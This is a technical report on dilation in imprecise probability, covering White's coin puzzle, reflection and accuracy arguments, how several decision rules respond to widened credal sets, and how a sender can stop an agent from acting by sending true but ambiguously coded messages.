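With a single probability measure, a message that leaves an event's probability unchanged is independent of that event. This doesn't hold for a set of measures, because the range of probabilities can stay the same while the probabilities under individual measures change. Pedersen and Wheeler give the example of a thick coin that lands black with probability 0.3, white with probability 0.3, and on its edge with probability 0.4. When it lands on its edge, an announcer calls it black or white for reasons unknown to the agent. The agent's probability that the second toss will be called black ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and hearing the first call doesn't change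 that range. But the announcer might choose the second colour based on the first, so the calls are dependent under some measures in the set.

Pedersen and Wheeler don't think this forces an agent to dilate in White's puzzle. They describe a model in which the announcement leaves H at 1/2, even though seeing the first coin would still dilate the probability of a match. No single credal set can have both properties. If H and a match each have probability 1/2, and H still has probability 1/2 given a match, then the probability of both is 1/4, so the probability of a match given H must be exactly 1/2 and doesn't dilate. Pedersen and Wheeler therefore construct a different set for each direction, which an agent that updates one set by generalized Bayes' rule can't do.

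They support the model with a betting test. On each toss the agent guesses heads or tails, and it wins or loses one euro if the coins match. If it guesses heads a fraction g of the time, its expected gain per toss is

(2g − 1)(2β − 1) / 2

Guessing at random, with g = 1/2, gives an expected gain of zero whatever the bias. If the agent favours one side, an opponent who knows this can choose β to make it lose. Pedersen and Wheeler take this as a sign that the announcement is irrelevant in practice. But the agent is safe because it guesses at random, and they concede that an agent in Walley's example could also secure an expected loss of zero, although they think dilation is right there. An agent that really treats heads as 50% likely after a match should accept either side of an even bet. If β is 0.3, an opponent who knows this will bet on tails after each match and win 0.40 euros per bet on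 average.

Frequencies also count against treating the message as irrelevant. If Jack tosses the same painted coin a thousand times, the tosses that land "E" up are all heads or all tails, depending on whether E is true. Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle*, argues that a frequency reading of the puzzle supports suspending judgment and so counts against White.

### The argument from reflection

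White also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about relevance. It uses Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which an agent that knows what probability it will rationally have tomorrow should have that probability today. Before the toss, Mark knows that his range for H will be 0 to 1 however the coin lands. Under the principle, his range should already be 0 to 1, which is absurd for a coin he knows to be fair.

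Mark can't avoid the problem by narrowing his range for E to 1/2 instead. He would also do that after either result, so by the same principle he should have started with E at 1/2 rather than with an imprecise probability.

Joyce replies that Mark won't end up in the same state of belief after both results. The ranges are equal, but the measures behind them have changed places:

| Probability of E | H before the toss | H if "E" lands up | H if "not E" lands up |
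|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Topey doesn't accept this. He points out that reflection still applies to precise agents who could end up in different states that give a proposition the same probability. In a fuller version of the party example, Mark gives Amanda a probability of 0.3 of having been there, and Becky and Carl 0.7 each. His friend Jill promises to tell him either that Becky was there if and only if Amanda was, or that Carl was there if and only if Amanda was. Topey calculates that Mark's probability for Amanda will be 0.5 in both cases. What Mark learns about Becky and Carl will depend on what Jill tells him, but that gives him no reason to wait before changing his mind about Amanda. Topey asks what feature of imprecise probabilities could make reflection fail for them when it holds here.

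The table suggests that the widening isn't a mistake. Reflection is plausible for a precise agent because the law of total probability makes its present probability the average of its possible future ones. That law also holds in every row of the table. As with Walley's tosses, the range from 0 to 1 appears after both results only because its ends come from different measures, and a range isn't an average. The encyclopedia compares this to a group of people with precise but different opinions about E. They all start by giving H a probability of 1/2 and disagree about it after the toss, but none of them has reasoned badly.

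Topey also argues that Joyce's reply has an odd consequence. After "E" lands up, Mark must have the same attitude to H as to E, and after "not E" lands up, the same attitude to H as to not-E. If his attitudes to H differ between the two cases, and the toss has taught him nothing about E, then his attitudes to E and not-E must have differed from the start. That seems wrong for someone with no evidence either way. But a defender of sets can accept this conclusion, because E and not-E play different roles in the agent's beliefs even though their ranges are the same. For example, someone who already holds a bet on E can remove all the risk by adding an equal bet on not-E, whereas a second bet on E would double it.

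These replies defend the agent's beliefs against the charge of inconsistency, but they don't make the predictable change in its behaviour harmless. Under the unanimity rule and maximin, the decision in the running example depends only on the range for H. Mark can therefore know in advance that after the toss he will refuse a bet that he would accept before it.

### What the range leaves out

Joyce's reply relies on the fact that two credal sets can give the same range for an event and still respond differently to evidence. Suppose Mark later learns that E is true. Under every measure that gave E a positive probability, the probability of H goes to 1 if the coin landed with "E" up and to 0 if it landed with "not E" up. An agent that had recorded only its range for H, which was 0 to 1 in both cases, couldn't know which of these updates to make.

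The same is true of precise values. The agent in Walley's example gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 on each toss, and so does an agent that knows the tosses are independent, but only the first agent's belief dilates. Beforehand, their probabilities differ only for events that involve both tosses, such as two heads.

This also bears on the complaint that dilation leaves an agent less informed after learning something true. In *Dilation and Informativeness* (2022), Seamus Bradley tries several ways of measuring how informed a credal set is and finds that the complaint doesn't hold up. In White's puzzle, Mark begins with four possible combinations of H and E, and the toss eliminates two of them. His probability measures don't move further apart overall, either. In their work on how sets spread out, Stewart and Nielsen compare two measures by total variation, the largest gap between the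 probabilities they give any event. If Mark's range for E runs from a to b, the largest such gap between any two of his measures is b − a both before and after the toss. However, his measures agreed about H before the toss, and now they disagree about it as much as they do about E. The unchanged overall distance therefore doesn't help him much if his decision depends only on H.

### Arguments from accuracy

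Some philosophers judge beliefs by how well they serve the aim of getting things right. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily* (2022), argue on these grounds that an agent with a single measure should never replace it with a set of measures that contains it. They call this change "dilating", but unlike dilation in the usual sense, it is not a response to new evidence.

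Their argument concerns questions that the agent must answer by guessing. An agent with a set of probability measures may guess any answer unless every measure makes some other answer more probable. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.4 and has to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. It should guess heads. If it widens its range for rain to 0.3–0.7, it may guess either. Judged by the agent's original measure, widening can only add worse guesses to the ones it could already make, so the agent has a reason not to widen.

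For this argument, Builes and colleagues assume that an imprecise belief is an incomplete ranking of propositions by confidence, that the agent must answer every question, and that it starts with a single measure. They reject the more common approach of scoring beliefs by their distance from the truth, partly because it can't rule out arbitrary widening. Under widely accepted conditions on the score, every precise probability has an imprecise counterpart that scores equally well whatever turns out to be true. In one version of that approach, someone who gives alien life a probability of 0.1 could move to the range from 0 to 1 and then to 0.9 without any evidence.

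None of this shows that Mark should resist dilation. He has received evidence, and his range for E was wide from the start, so he never had a single measure. Suppose that after a match he must guess either that the coin landed heads or that another coin, with a 0.6 chance of heads, will land heads. The first guess is better on the measure that gave E a probability of 0.9, but the second is better on the measure that gave it 0.1. No single measure is authoritative enough to show that the wider range is a mistake.

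Builes and colleagues also conclude that an agent with a set may adopt any single measure in it, since the set's guesses never have higher expected accuracy under that measure than the measure's own guesses. Mark could then undo the dilation by choosing a measure that gives H a probability of 1/2. But he has no accuracy-based reason to prefer it to one that gives H a probability of 0.1, which would also stop him from acting in the running example. Builes and colleagues note that narrowing a set permits no new actions if the agent's decision rule, like E-admissibility, already allowed any option that is best under some measure in the set. An agent whose rule avoids ambiguity, as maximin does, may have a practical reason to keep the wider set.

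Builes and colleagues' framework also makes the substantial assumption that the agent must answer. They admit that if the agent could decline, the framework would no longer show that a precise agent should prefer its own probabilities to all others. An agent that can always do nothing is similar to one that can decline to answer.

### When someone else chooses the evidence

The case for dilation doesn't depend on why the message arrived. Jack may toss the painted coin to stop Mark from betting on heads. If Mark knows how the coin was painted and that the toss was fair, his range for H should be the same as if Jack meant well. An adversary can therefore dilate an agent's beliefs without deceiving it or causing it to make a mistake. The agent can protect itself by treating E as 50% likely, but it has no evidence for that figure, and someone who knows whether E is true can profit from the agent's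 use of it.

Even if the agent accepts the wider range, what it should do depends on its decision rule. It may also have reason to change how it updates or which sets of probabilities it starts with. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* (2014), examine both changes as ways to avoid or reduce dilation.

An agent should also consider whether the sender could have told it something else. In White's puzzle, a coin toss determines which side Mark sees, so he can simply condition on the match. In the party example, Jill chooses what to tell Mark. If the three guests made their decisions independently, and Jill picks at random when both of her possible statements are true, Mark's probability that Amanda came should be 0.43 after either statement. Topey's figure of 0.5 would be right if Mark had learned the same fact in a way that didn't depend on Jill's choice.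 The correction doesn't affect Topey's argument about reflection, because the probability is still the same whichever statement Jill makes.

Mark is worse off if he doesn't know how Jill chooses when both statements are true. Once she has promised to make one of the two statements, he knows that at least one is true, so his probability that Amanda came is exactly 0.43. If Jill always mentions Becky when she can, hearing about Becky raises the probability to 0.5. If she mentions Becky only when she can't mention Carl, hearing about Becky lowers it to 0.3. The same holds for Carl with the roles reversed. Mark's probability therefore dilates from 0.43 to the range 0.3–0.5 whichever statement she makes, even though he had a precise probability for every combination of guests.

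## When a wider set stops an agent from acting

A wider range for H changes the agent's choice only if it reaches the probability at which acting stops being worthwhile. That probability depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose.

### The stopping threshold

Suppose acting gains g if H is true and loses l if H is false, while doing nothing pays 0. Under a measure that gives H the probability p, acting is worth

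p · g − (1 − p) · l = p · (g + l) − l

which is positive when p is above l / (g + l). The unanimity rule requires this of every measure in the credal set, so the agent acts only if

L(H) > l / (g + l)

In the running example, g is 2 and l is 1, so the threshold is 1/3. The condition doesn't include the upper probability, so the agent stops once L(H) falls to 1/3, even if some of its measures give H probability 1.

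Pease and Whitmeyer derive such a threshold in *Playing It Safe* (2026) for any two options when there are two possible states and neither option is better in both. The threshold is the cautious option's advantage when H is false, divided by the sum of that advantage and the bold option's advantage when H is true.

How much dilation it takes to stop the agent depends on how far its lower probability starts above the threshold. The four bets below are all worth 0.5 to an agent that gives H a probability of exactly 1/2:

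| Gain if H is true | Loss if H is false | Threshold | Fall in L(H) that stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility with a single measure is indifferent between these bets. Under the unanimity rule, the last bet is much easier to block than the first. Each fall of 0.01 in L(H) reduces the lowest expected utility by 0.01 · (g + l), so a smaller fall is enough to block a bet with larger possible gains and losses.

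A slight widening can therefore be enough to stop an agent from acting. In the contamination model with ε = 0.1, an uninformative observation with two equally likely results widened the range from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59. Before the observation, an agent with those beliefs would accept a bet that gains 4 or loses 3, because its lowest expected utility is 7 × 0.45 − 3 = 0.15. After the observation, the lowest expected utility falls to −0.14, and the agent declines. It would still accept a bet that gains 2 or loses 1, whose lowest expected utility is 0.23.

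With full dilation, L(H) is 0, which is below the threshold whenever the possible loss is positive, so the size of the gain no longer matters. The agent would turn down a chance to win a million if it might lose a penny.

### Six rules after the same message

The other decision rules respond differently. Suppose that in the running example a message dilates the probability of H from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, so the expected utility of acting ranges from −1 to 2. The table also covers a milder message, which leaves the probability of H between 0.3 and 0.7 and the expected utility of acting between −0.1 and 1.1.

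| Rule | H from 0.3 to 0.7 | H from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Maximin expected utility | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Maximality | Permits both | Permits both |
| E-admissibility | Permits both | Permits both |
| Hurwicz, with weight α on the worst case | Acts if α is below 11/12 | Acts if α is below 2/3 |
| Minimax regret | Acts | Acts |
| Minimax regret, if the agent may randomize | Acts with probability 11/12 | Acts with probability 2/3 |

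After full dilation, acting has a Hurwicz value of 2(1 − α) − α = 2 − 3α, which is positive when α is below 2/3. Under minimax regret, the agent acts, because acting falls short of the best option by at most 1 (when H is certainly false), while doing nothing can fall short by 2 (when H is certainly true). If the agent can randomize, acting with probability q changes these shortfalls to q and 2(1 − q). The larger one is smallest when they are equal, at q = 2/3. The Hurwicz and randomizing rows show the same fractions because the threshold for α and the probability q both equal U / (U − L), where U and L are the highest and lowest expected utilities of acting.

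Maximality and E-admissibility leave the decision to the agent's tie-breaking rule. An agent that breaks ties by keeping the status quo behaves just like one that follows the unanimity rule. If it tosses a coin, it acts half the time. It could also do whatever it would have done without the message, in which case dilation doesn't affect its behaviour. A commenter on *Cluelessness*, an online essay about agents who can't rank their options, defends a similar policy, that if an argument shows only that you can't tell what to do, you should do what you would have done had the argument been wrong. Another commenter objects that this is not a response to the right reasons. That may be true, but a permissive rule doesn't require a separate justification for the tie-break.

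In this problem, an agent that uses either minimax regret without randomizing or the Hurwicz rule with α = 1/2 acts whenever the middle of the range for H is above 1/3. Widening the range evenly around 1/2 can't stop the agent, but widening it unevenly can. Suppose an observation has two possible results. One has a probability of 1/6 and proves H false, and the other has a probability of 5/6 and makes H 60% likely. The probability of H starts at 5/6 × 0.6 = 1/2, but the agent has no idea which result is which. Its credal set contains one measure for each possibility, along with their mixtures. Whichever result occurs, the range for H becomes 0 to 0.6, and the expected utility of acting ranges from −1 to 0.8. The largest regret is now 1 for acting and 0.8 for doing nothing, so an agent that uses minimax regret stops. Acting has a value of −0.1 under the Hurwicz rule, so an agent that uses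 that rule stops too.

### When doing nothing is also risky

In the running example, the unanimity rule and maximin both favour doing nothing. The unanimity rule favours it because it is the status quo. Maximin treats all options alike, and selects doing nothing only because dilation can't lower that option's worst case.

Pease and Whitmeyer call one option safer than another if an agent prefers it under a wider set of beliefs as the agent becomes more risk-averse. They show that, with two states and neither option better in both, this holds exactly when the safer option's payoffs lie within the range of the other's. Doing nothing is the safer option here because its payoff of 0 lies between the payoffs from acting, −1 and 2. Pease and Whitmeyer's result concerns agents with a single measure, but it applies to each measure in a set, so risk aversion makes an agent easier to stop. If the agent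 in the running example counted losses at one and a half times their size, its threshold for acting would rise from 0.33 to 0.43.

In practice, doing nothing seldom has a fixed payoff. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a 2026 forum discussion, makes the familiar point that doing nothing is itself doing something, though its direct effects may be smaller. Suppose H is the proposition that a dam is failing, and acting means lowering the reservoir. Acting still pays +2 if H is true and −1 if it is false, but doing nothing now costs 3 if H is true and nothing if it is false. After full dilation, the options compare as follows:

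| Option | If H is true | If H is false | Range of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the reservoir | 2 | −1 | −1 to 2 |
| Do nothing | −3 | 0 | −3 to 0 |

Doing nothing now has the worse worst case, so the maximin agent lowers the reservoir. The unanimity rule compares the options one measure at a time. Under a measure that gives H probability p, acting is better by 6p − 1, so the threshold falls to 1/6. An agent using this rule now takes more dilation to stop, but full dilation is still enough, because some measures then make it almost certain that the dam is sound. If doing nothing also led to a loss of more than 1 when the dam is sound, acting would be better in both states, and no change in the probability of H could stop either agent.

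If the operators were already lowering the reservoir, they would keep lowering it under the unanimity rule after full dilation, because stopping is not better under every measure either. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, they would also go ahead if they had only planned to lower it.

### Can an agent be stuck without a sender?

Some theorists argue that realistic credal sets are so wide that requiring unanimity gives no guidance, even when nobody is manipulating the evidence. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, makes this argument about impartial altruists, who judge actions by their total consequences for everyone, however distant. To prefer one action on these grounds, they would have to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. DiGiovanni argues that they understand the consequences too coarsely to expect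 this. People who try to improve the long-run future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed the apparent value of an intervention, and there are probably more to discover. For any two actions, some reasonable ways of filling in the details therefore favor one and some favor the other.

This argument leads to incomparability, which doesn't have to mean inaction. Maximality then permits every action, and DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide the choice. An agent that followed the unanimity rule and cared only about total consequences would stay with the status quo indefinitely, so no one would need to send it a message to keep it there.

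DiGiovanni doesn't extend the argument to ordinary decisions. People can justifiably compare their options when they understand how an action produces its effects and have a record of success in similar cases. An agent that cares about a limited outcome, such as the state of a dam, may therefore act readily until someone dilates its beliefs.

DiGiovanni collects and answers several objections to the argument. One is that we always have to choose something, so no two options are incomparable. He replies that having to choose gives us no reason to favour either option. Another objection is that precise probabilities lead to better decisions in practice. He thinks this begs the question, because averaging performance over many decision problems already assumes a precise distribution over those problems. This reply is less persuasive for small, repeated decisions, where past frequencies may supply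 such a distribution. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that an agent with incomparable options can lose money through a series of trades. DiGiovanni answers that this argument depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that an agent should choose at each point as if its earlier choices had never happened. He finds this principle less plausible than the premises that lead to incomparability.

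Some critics think the conclusion is too strong. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes the modest claim that a question is hard from the claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation about it, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni accepts that much more evidence and better models might make some actions comparable, but he expects both to be very hard to get.

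### Should one measure have a veto?

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) accepts wide credal sets but objects to requiring unanimity among their members. Suppose the expected value of an action, compared with doing nothing, ranges from just below zero to 1,000,000. Maximality permits the agent to do nothing, however high the upper end is. In another case, a group of beings faces lifelong torture, and the expected effect of an action ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality again permits inaction, and maximin requires it. Vinding finds both verdicts implausible.

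He also objects that the verdict changes abruptly. If a trivial piece of evidence moves the lower end from just below zero to just above it, maximality switches from no preference to a strict preference, even though much stronger evidence may have made no difference before. Defenders of imprecise probabilities admit that the edges of a credal set are vague, so the switch may depend on an arbitrary choice of boundary. Vinding doesn't think that limiting the problem to distant consequences helps. If exotic possibilities count, even ordinary safety precautions may not come out better on every probability function in the set, and if exotic possibilities are excluded, a slightly longer time horizon will at some point turn a clear preference into no preference.

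Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. For an action whose expected utility relative to doing nothing ranges from L, below zero, to U, above zero, he offers this index as a simple illustration:

D = (L + U) / (U − L)

D approaches 1 as the lower end approaches zero, and −1 as the upper end approaches zero. In the running example, D is (−1 + 2) / 3 = 1/3 after full dilation, which mildly favours acting. For the bet that gains 4 or loses 3, D is 0.79 after the small widening that stopped the agent under the unanimity rule.

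In the comments on Vinding's essay, a defender of maximality replies that a credal set contains no information about how much each measure should count. On this view, a measure belongs to the set because the evidence doesn't rule it out, so it makes no sense to call it an outlier or to say that most of the set conflicts with it. Vinding answers that if the boundary between plausible and implausible measures is vague, plausibility probably comes in degrees. The defender responds that it can be unsettled whether one measure is more plausible than another even if plausibility has no degrees. Which of them is right may depend on how the agent arrived at its set. An agent with a contamination neighbourhood starts from one central measure, so it has some basis for giving the extremes less weight, but Mark has no such basis in White's coin puzzle.

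One of the judges of the essay competition that Vinding entered raised a different problem. Vinding extends his index to pairs of risky options by comparing the middles of their ranges, and the result can change when the same background prospect is added to both. Vinding gives an example with four measures at the corners of the credal set:

| Prospect | Expected values under the four measures | Range |
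|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A with the background Z | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with the background Z | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

Z is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the four measures. Adding it leaves the difference between A and B unchanged under each measure, but the comparison of midpoints now favours B. Vinding suggests this may be acceptable, since the background affects the range of total value each option could have. Maximin also switches from A to B. The unanimity rule is unaffected by Z, because it depends only on the differences between options under each measure.

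DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, doubts that degrees of preference would help with the hardest cases. If an agent can't say whether an action's possible upside is larger than its possible downside, the degree of preference will be as unclear as the preference itself. Vinding expects fewer unclear cases than under maximality. *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* reports that Vinding's essay shared second place among 76 entries, but that the entries hadn't significantly changed the judges' minds.

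A graded preference would make small widenings much less useful to an adversary, but an adversary could still stop the agent. After the two-result observation that left H between 0 and 0.6, Vinding's index for acting is (−1 + 0.8) / 1.8, or about −0.11, so an agent that followed its sign would do nothing.

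## True messages that can stop the agent

A sender can stop the agent from acting, without lying or finding evidence against H, by sending a true message that the agent doesn't know how to interpret. The message may be in a code the agent can't read, it may compare H with something the agent knows little about, or it may be one fact that the sender picked from several by a rule the agent doesn't know. Below, the agent updates by generalized Bayes' rule and acts only if every measure favours acting. Calculations that use the running example, or that appear without a named source, are original to this report.

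### Reporting the truth in a secret code

*Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2021) describes a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo. A new policy would be better than the status quo in one of two equally likely states of the world and worse in the other, and a voter who learns nothing more prefers the new policy. The politician commits to revealing the state perfectly, but doesn't specify which message goes with which state.

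To apply this to the running example, suppose that the sender controls a lamp that can show red or blue. Under one coding, red means that H is true and blue means that it is false. Under the other coding, the colours are reversed. Let c be the probability that a measure gives the first coding, and suppose that the choice of coding has nothing to do with H. Then

P(H and red) = c/2

P(not H and red) = (1 − c)/2

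so the probability of H is c after red and, by the same steps, 1 − c after blue. If the agent knows nothing about the coding, c can be anything from 0 to 1. Either colour therefore widens the probability of H from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The lowest expected utility of acting falls from 0.5 to −1, and the agent stops, although anyone who had the key could tell from the colour whether H was true.

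A sender can't always stop an agent that knows how the messages depend on H. In Cheng's example, the politician can get such a voter to keep the status quo at most three quarters of the time. The same limit holds in the running example. The sender reaches it by always showing red if H is false, and tossing a fair coin to choose between red and blue if H is true. Red then appears three quarters of the time and lowers the probability of H to 1/3, where the expected value of acting is zero. Blue proves that H is true, so the agent acts. With the secret code, the agent stops every time, though the next section shows that this advantage depends on how the agent plans.

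The sender needs a reliable link between the lamp and H, so it must know whether H is true or have a device that responds to whether H is true. It must also keep the agent ignorant of the coding. Cheng adds that the sender should not control which coding applies, because the agent could then infer something about the coding from what the sender wants. The sender can leave the choice to a third party or to a draw from an urn of unknown composition, like Ellsberg's.

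A sender that must never state a falsehood also has to choose its signals carefully. In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) use a computer that reports the colour of a ball truthfully or in reverse, depending on a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition. Participants knew this, but some reports could still misstate the ball's colour. A lamp avoids the problem because its colour is not a statement about H.

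The code doesn't need to be perfectly accurate. Shishkin and Ortoleva illustrate dilation with a message that might be right 80% of the time, right 20% of the time, or anything in between. It widens a probability of 1/2 to the range 0.2–0.8, whichever message arrives. More generally, if a message has accuracy q but the agent doesn't know its direction, the range runs from 1 − q to q:

| Accuracy q | Range for H after either message | Lowest expected utility of acting | Does the agent act? |
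|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 | −0.40 | No |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 | No |

The agent stops once q reaches 2/3, because the lower probability is then at the threshold of 1/3. A more accurate message reduces the lower probability further. For other bets, the accuracy required is one minus the stopping threshold. An accuracy of 0.57 is enough to block the bet that gains 4 or loses 3, while blocking the bet that gains 1.1 or loses 0.1 requires 0.92. An agent that starts out more confident in H is harder to stop. If it gives H a probability of 0.8, the message needs an accuracy of at least 8/9 to block the running example's bet.

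A sender that has only weak messages can repeat them. Suppose each flash of the lamp is 60% accurate, errors are independent, and the coding stays the same. The agent is still willing to act after one flash. Two flashes of the same colour widen the range to 0.31–0.69 and stop the agent, but one red and one blue cancel out. As the number of flashes grows, one colour becomes almost certain to lead by at least two, which is enough to stop the agent.

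The method fails if the agent knows enough about the coding. If all its measures put c between 0.4 and 0.6, a perfectly accurate lamp leaves the probability of H between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent acts. If they put c between 0.7 and 0.9, red raises the probability of H to 0.7–0.9 and encourages the agent to act. Blue lowers it to 0.1–0.3 and the agent stops, but its caution is justified because acting is now the worse choice on every measure. The sender also runs a risk when H is true, because the agent will be certain of H if it gets hold of the key.

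### Comparing H with something the agent can't judge

The sender can use a question on which the agent is already ignorant instead of inventing a code. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* takes an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which the greatest boxer and the greatest wrestler are about to fight and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events reports either that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won, or that it landed heads if and only if the boxer lost. Nobody knows how likely the boxer was to win, so either report widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to the range 0 to 1.

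The example works like White's painted coin, but here the message is an ordinary true statement. Let E be any proposition independent of H under every measure, and suppose the agent's range for E is 0.2 to 0.8. By White's formula, the agent's range for H becomes 0.2 to 0.8 whether it learns that H and E have the same truth value or that they have different ones. The lowest expected utility of acting is then −0.4, so the agent stops.

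The lamp is a special case of this. If E is the proposition that red means H is true, a red light amounts to the statement that H and E match. With the lamp, the sender creates the agent's ignorance about the coding, whereas in other cases the sender has to find an E about which the agent is already ignorant.

E must have a wide enough range of probabilities. To be sure of stopping the agent in the running example, the sender needs an E whose lower probability is at most 1/3, in case H and E match, and whose upper probability is at least 2/3, in case they don't. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 is too narrow. A range of 0.6 to 0.9 works only if H and E don't match, and even then acting is still better on some measures, because H's probability is then between 0.1 and 0.4. The sender must know whether H and E have the same truth value, but not whether either is true. It should also choose an E that the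 agent can't check, since an agent that discovers whether E is true will know whether H is.

White's formula assumes H and E are independent. If the agent doesn't know whether they are, a much narrower range for E is enough. Suppose E's probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the agent knows nothing about how E relates to H. One measure gives E a probability of 0.45 and rules out H and E both being true. H and E can then match only if both are false, so after a match this measure gives H a probability of 0. Another measure gives E a probability of 0.55 and rules out both being false, so after a match it gives H a probability of 1. The same happens, with different measures, if the agent learns that H and E don't match. The boxing example also leaves the relationship between the coin and the fight unspecified.

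The formula also assumes that the choice of E doesn't depend on whether H is true. Suppose the sender knows H is true and searches for another true claim, E, that the agent considers unlikely, with a probability range of 0.1 to 0.3. The sender can then truthfully say that H and E are either both true or both false, and an agent that applies White's formula will lower its probability for H to 0.1 to 0.3. This is a mistake because the sender could have made a similar statement if H were false, by finding a false claim that the agent considers unlikely. An agent that suspects such a search has to consider why the sender chose this E. The formula is safe if someone else chose E, or if the sender committed to it before knowing whether H was true.

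### Choosing which fact to disclose

The agent faces the same difficulty whenever the sender can choose between several true statements. In the standard example, three prisoners, A, B and C, are awaiting execution, and the governor has picked one at random for a pardon. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard must answer truthfully and names B.

If the governor pardoned C, the guard had to name B. If the governor pardoned A, the guard could have named either B or C. Write δ for the probability that he would have named B in that case. Then

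P(A has the pardon | guard names B) = (δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ / (1 + δ)

If the guard's habits are completely unknown, δ can be anything from 0 to 1, and A's chance of a pardon widens from exactly 1/3 to the range 0 to 1/2. If the guard names C instead, the formula has 1 − δ in place of δ and gives the same range. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* emphasizes that the two answers reach the same end of the range under opposite assumptions about the guard. A guard who always names C when he has a choice makes A's chance 0 after the answer "B" but 1/2 after the answer "C", and no guard could lower A's chance with both answers.

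Suppose an agent can bet on A's pardon, gaining 3 if A has it and losing 1 if not. The bet is worth 4p − 1 at a probability of p, so the agent needs a probability above 1/4 to accept it. (The bet in the running example wouldn't work here because it is worth nothing at a probability of 1/3.) Before the guard speaks, the bet is worth 1/3, and the agent accepts it. After the guard gives either name, the bet's expected utility ranges from −1 to 1, and the agent refuses it.

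This method requires less of the sender than the others, in which he has to arrange a code or find an obscure proposition. The guard only needs a choice between true answers when A has the pardon, and the agent must not know how he chooses. Even rough knowledge of this would let the agent act, since it will accept the bet after either name if all its measures put δ between 1/3 and 2/3.

*Probability and Ambiguity* (2024) quotes a version of the puzzle in which A asks the warden in advance to toss a coin if he has a choice of names. This fixes δ at 1/2, so A's chance of a pardon stays at 1/3. The warden objects that A would learn of his pardon if he saw the toss, so the warden has to toss the coin out of A's sight, and A has to trust him to do so.

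A learns both that B will die and that the guard chose to mention B. Conditioning only on B's death avoids the problem but ignores the guard's choice. It leaves A and C with equal chances, so A's chance rises to 1/2. *Updating Probabilities* shows that this result is correct only if the guard was certain to name B when A had the pardon. No guard could satisfy this condition for both possible answers.

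De Cooman and Zaffalon give the general theory in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. They list the observations that each state of the world could produce and assume nothing about how one of them is selected. They find that an agent that starts with a precise probability for every state can safely ignore the selection rule only if every state that could have produced the observation had to produce it. The agent can sometimes arrange this by asking a better question. If A asks whether B will die and the guard has to answer, "yes" is the only possible answer when A or C has the pardon. A "yes" tells A the same fact about B as before, but because the guard had no choice of answer, A's chance of a pardon rises to exactly 1/2. After a "no", it falls to 0.

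De Cooman and Zaffalon apply their method to the Monty Hall puzzle, which has almost the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the third door. If the contestant has no idea how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats, the probability that the car is behind the original door ranges from 0 to 1/2. Switching is better under every measure except the one that gives 1/2, where it is equally good. A contestant who follows the unanimity rule and treats the original door as the status quo therefore stays with it, but would switch for any bonus, however small.

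A sender that is also free to say nothing has far more power. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove that if no state of the world forces the sender to make a particular statement, the agent's earlier probabilities have almost no effect on what it believes after hearing that statement. The agent can conclude only that the true state is one it hadn't already ruled out and in which the sender could have made the statement. If the guard could have refused to answer, then after he names B, A's chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

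Withholding information can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a patient has a 99% chance of being free of a disease, and a perfectly accurate test would show whether they have it, but the result is missing. Results might go missing only when they are negative, or only when they are positive. If the agent can't rule out either, its probability that the patient is healthy widens from 0.99 to the whole range from 0 to 1. This isn't strictly dilation, because receiving the result would remove all uncertainty. But a sender that controls the result can stop the agent every time by withholding it.

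Taken literally, the theorem makes the agent very easy to stop. In the running example, the sender could stop it with a true remark about the weather if the sender might have kept quiet and the agent puts no limit on how the remark could depend on H. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept that complete ignorance about a selection rule leads to complete ignorance about the answer, and they recommend finding out more about why the data are incomplete. An agent usually knows at least a little about why, and it needs to include that knowledge in its credal set.

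A wide probability range can protect an agent against someone on the other side of a trade who knows more. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, compares the gap between lower and upper probability to the gap between the prices at which a market will buy and sell a share. The price gap widens when a company is about to report its earnings, because some traders may have private information. But a wide range doesn't protect the agent against a sender that only wants to keep it out of the market, because that sender succeeds when the agent refuses to trade.

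### The message has to point either way

How little the agent needs to know becomes clearer when we write generalized Bayes' rule in terms of odds. For each measure and any message m,

P(H | m) / P(not H | m) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(m | H) / P(m | not H)

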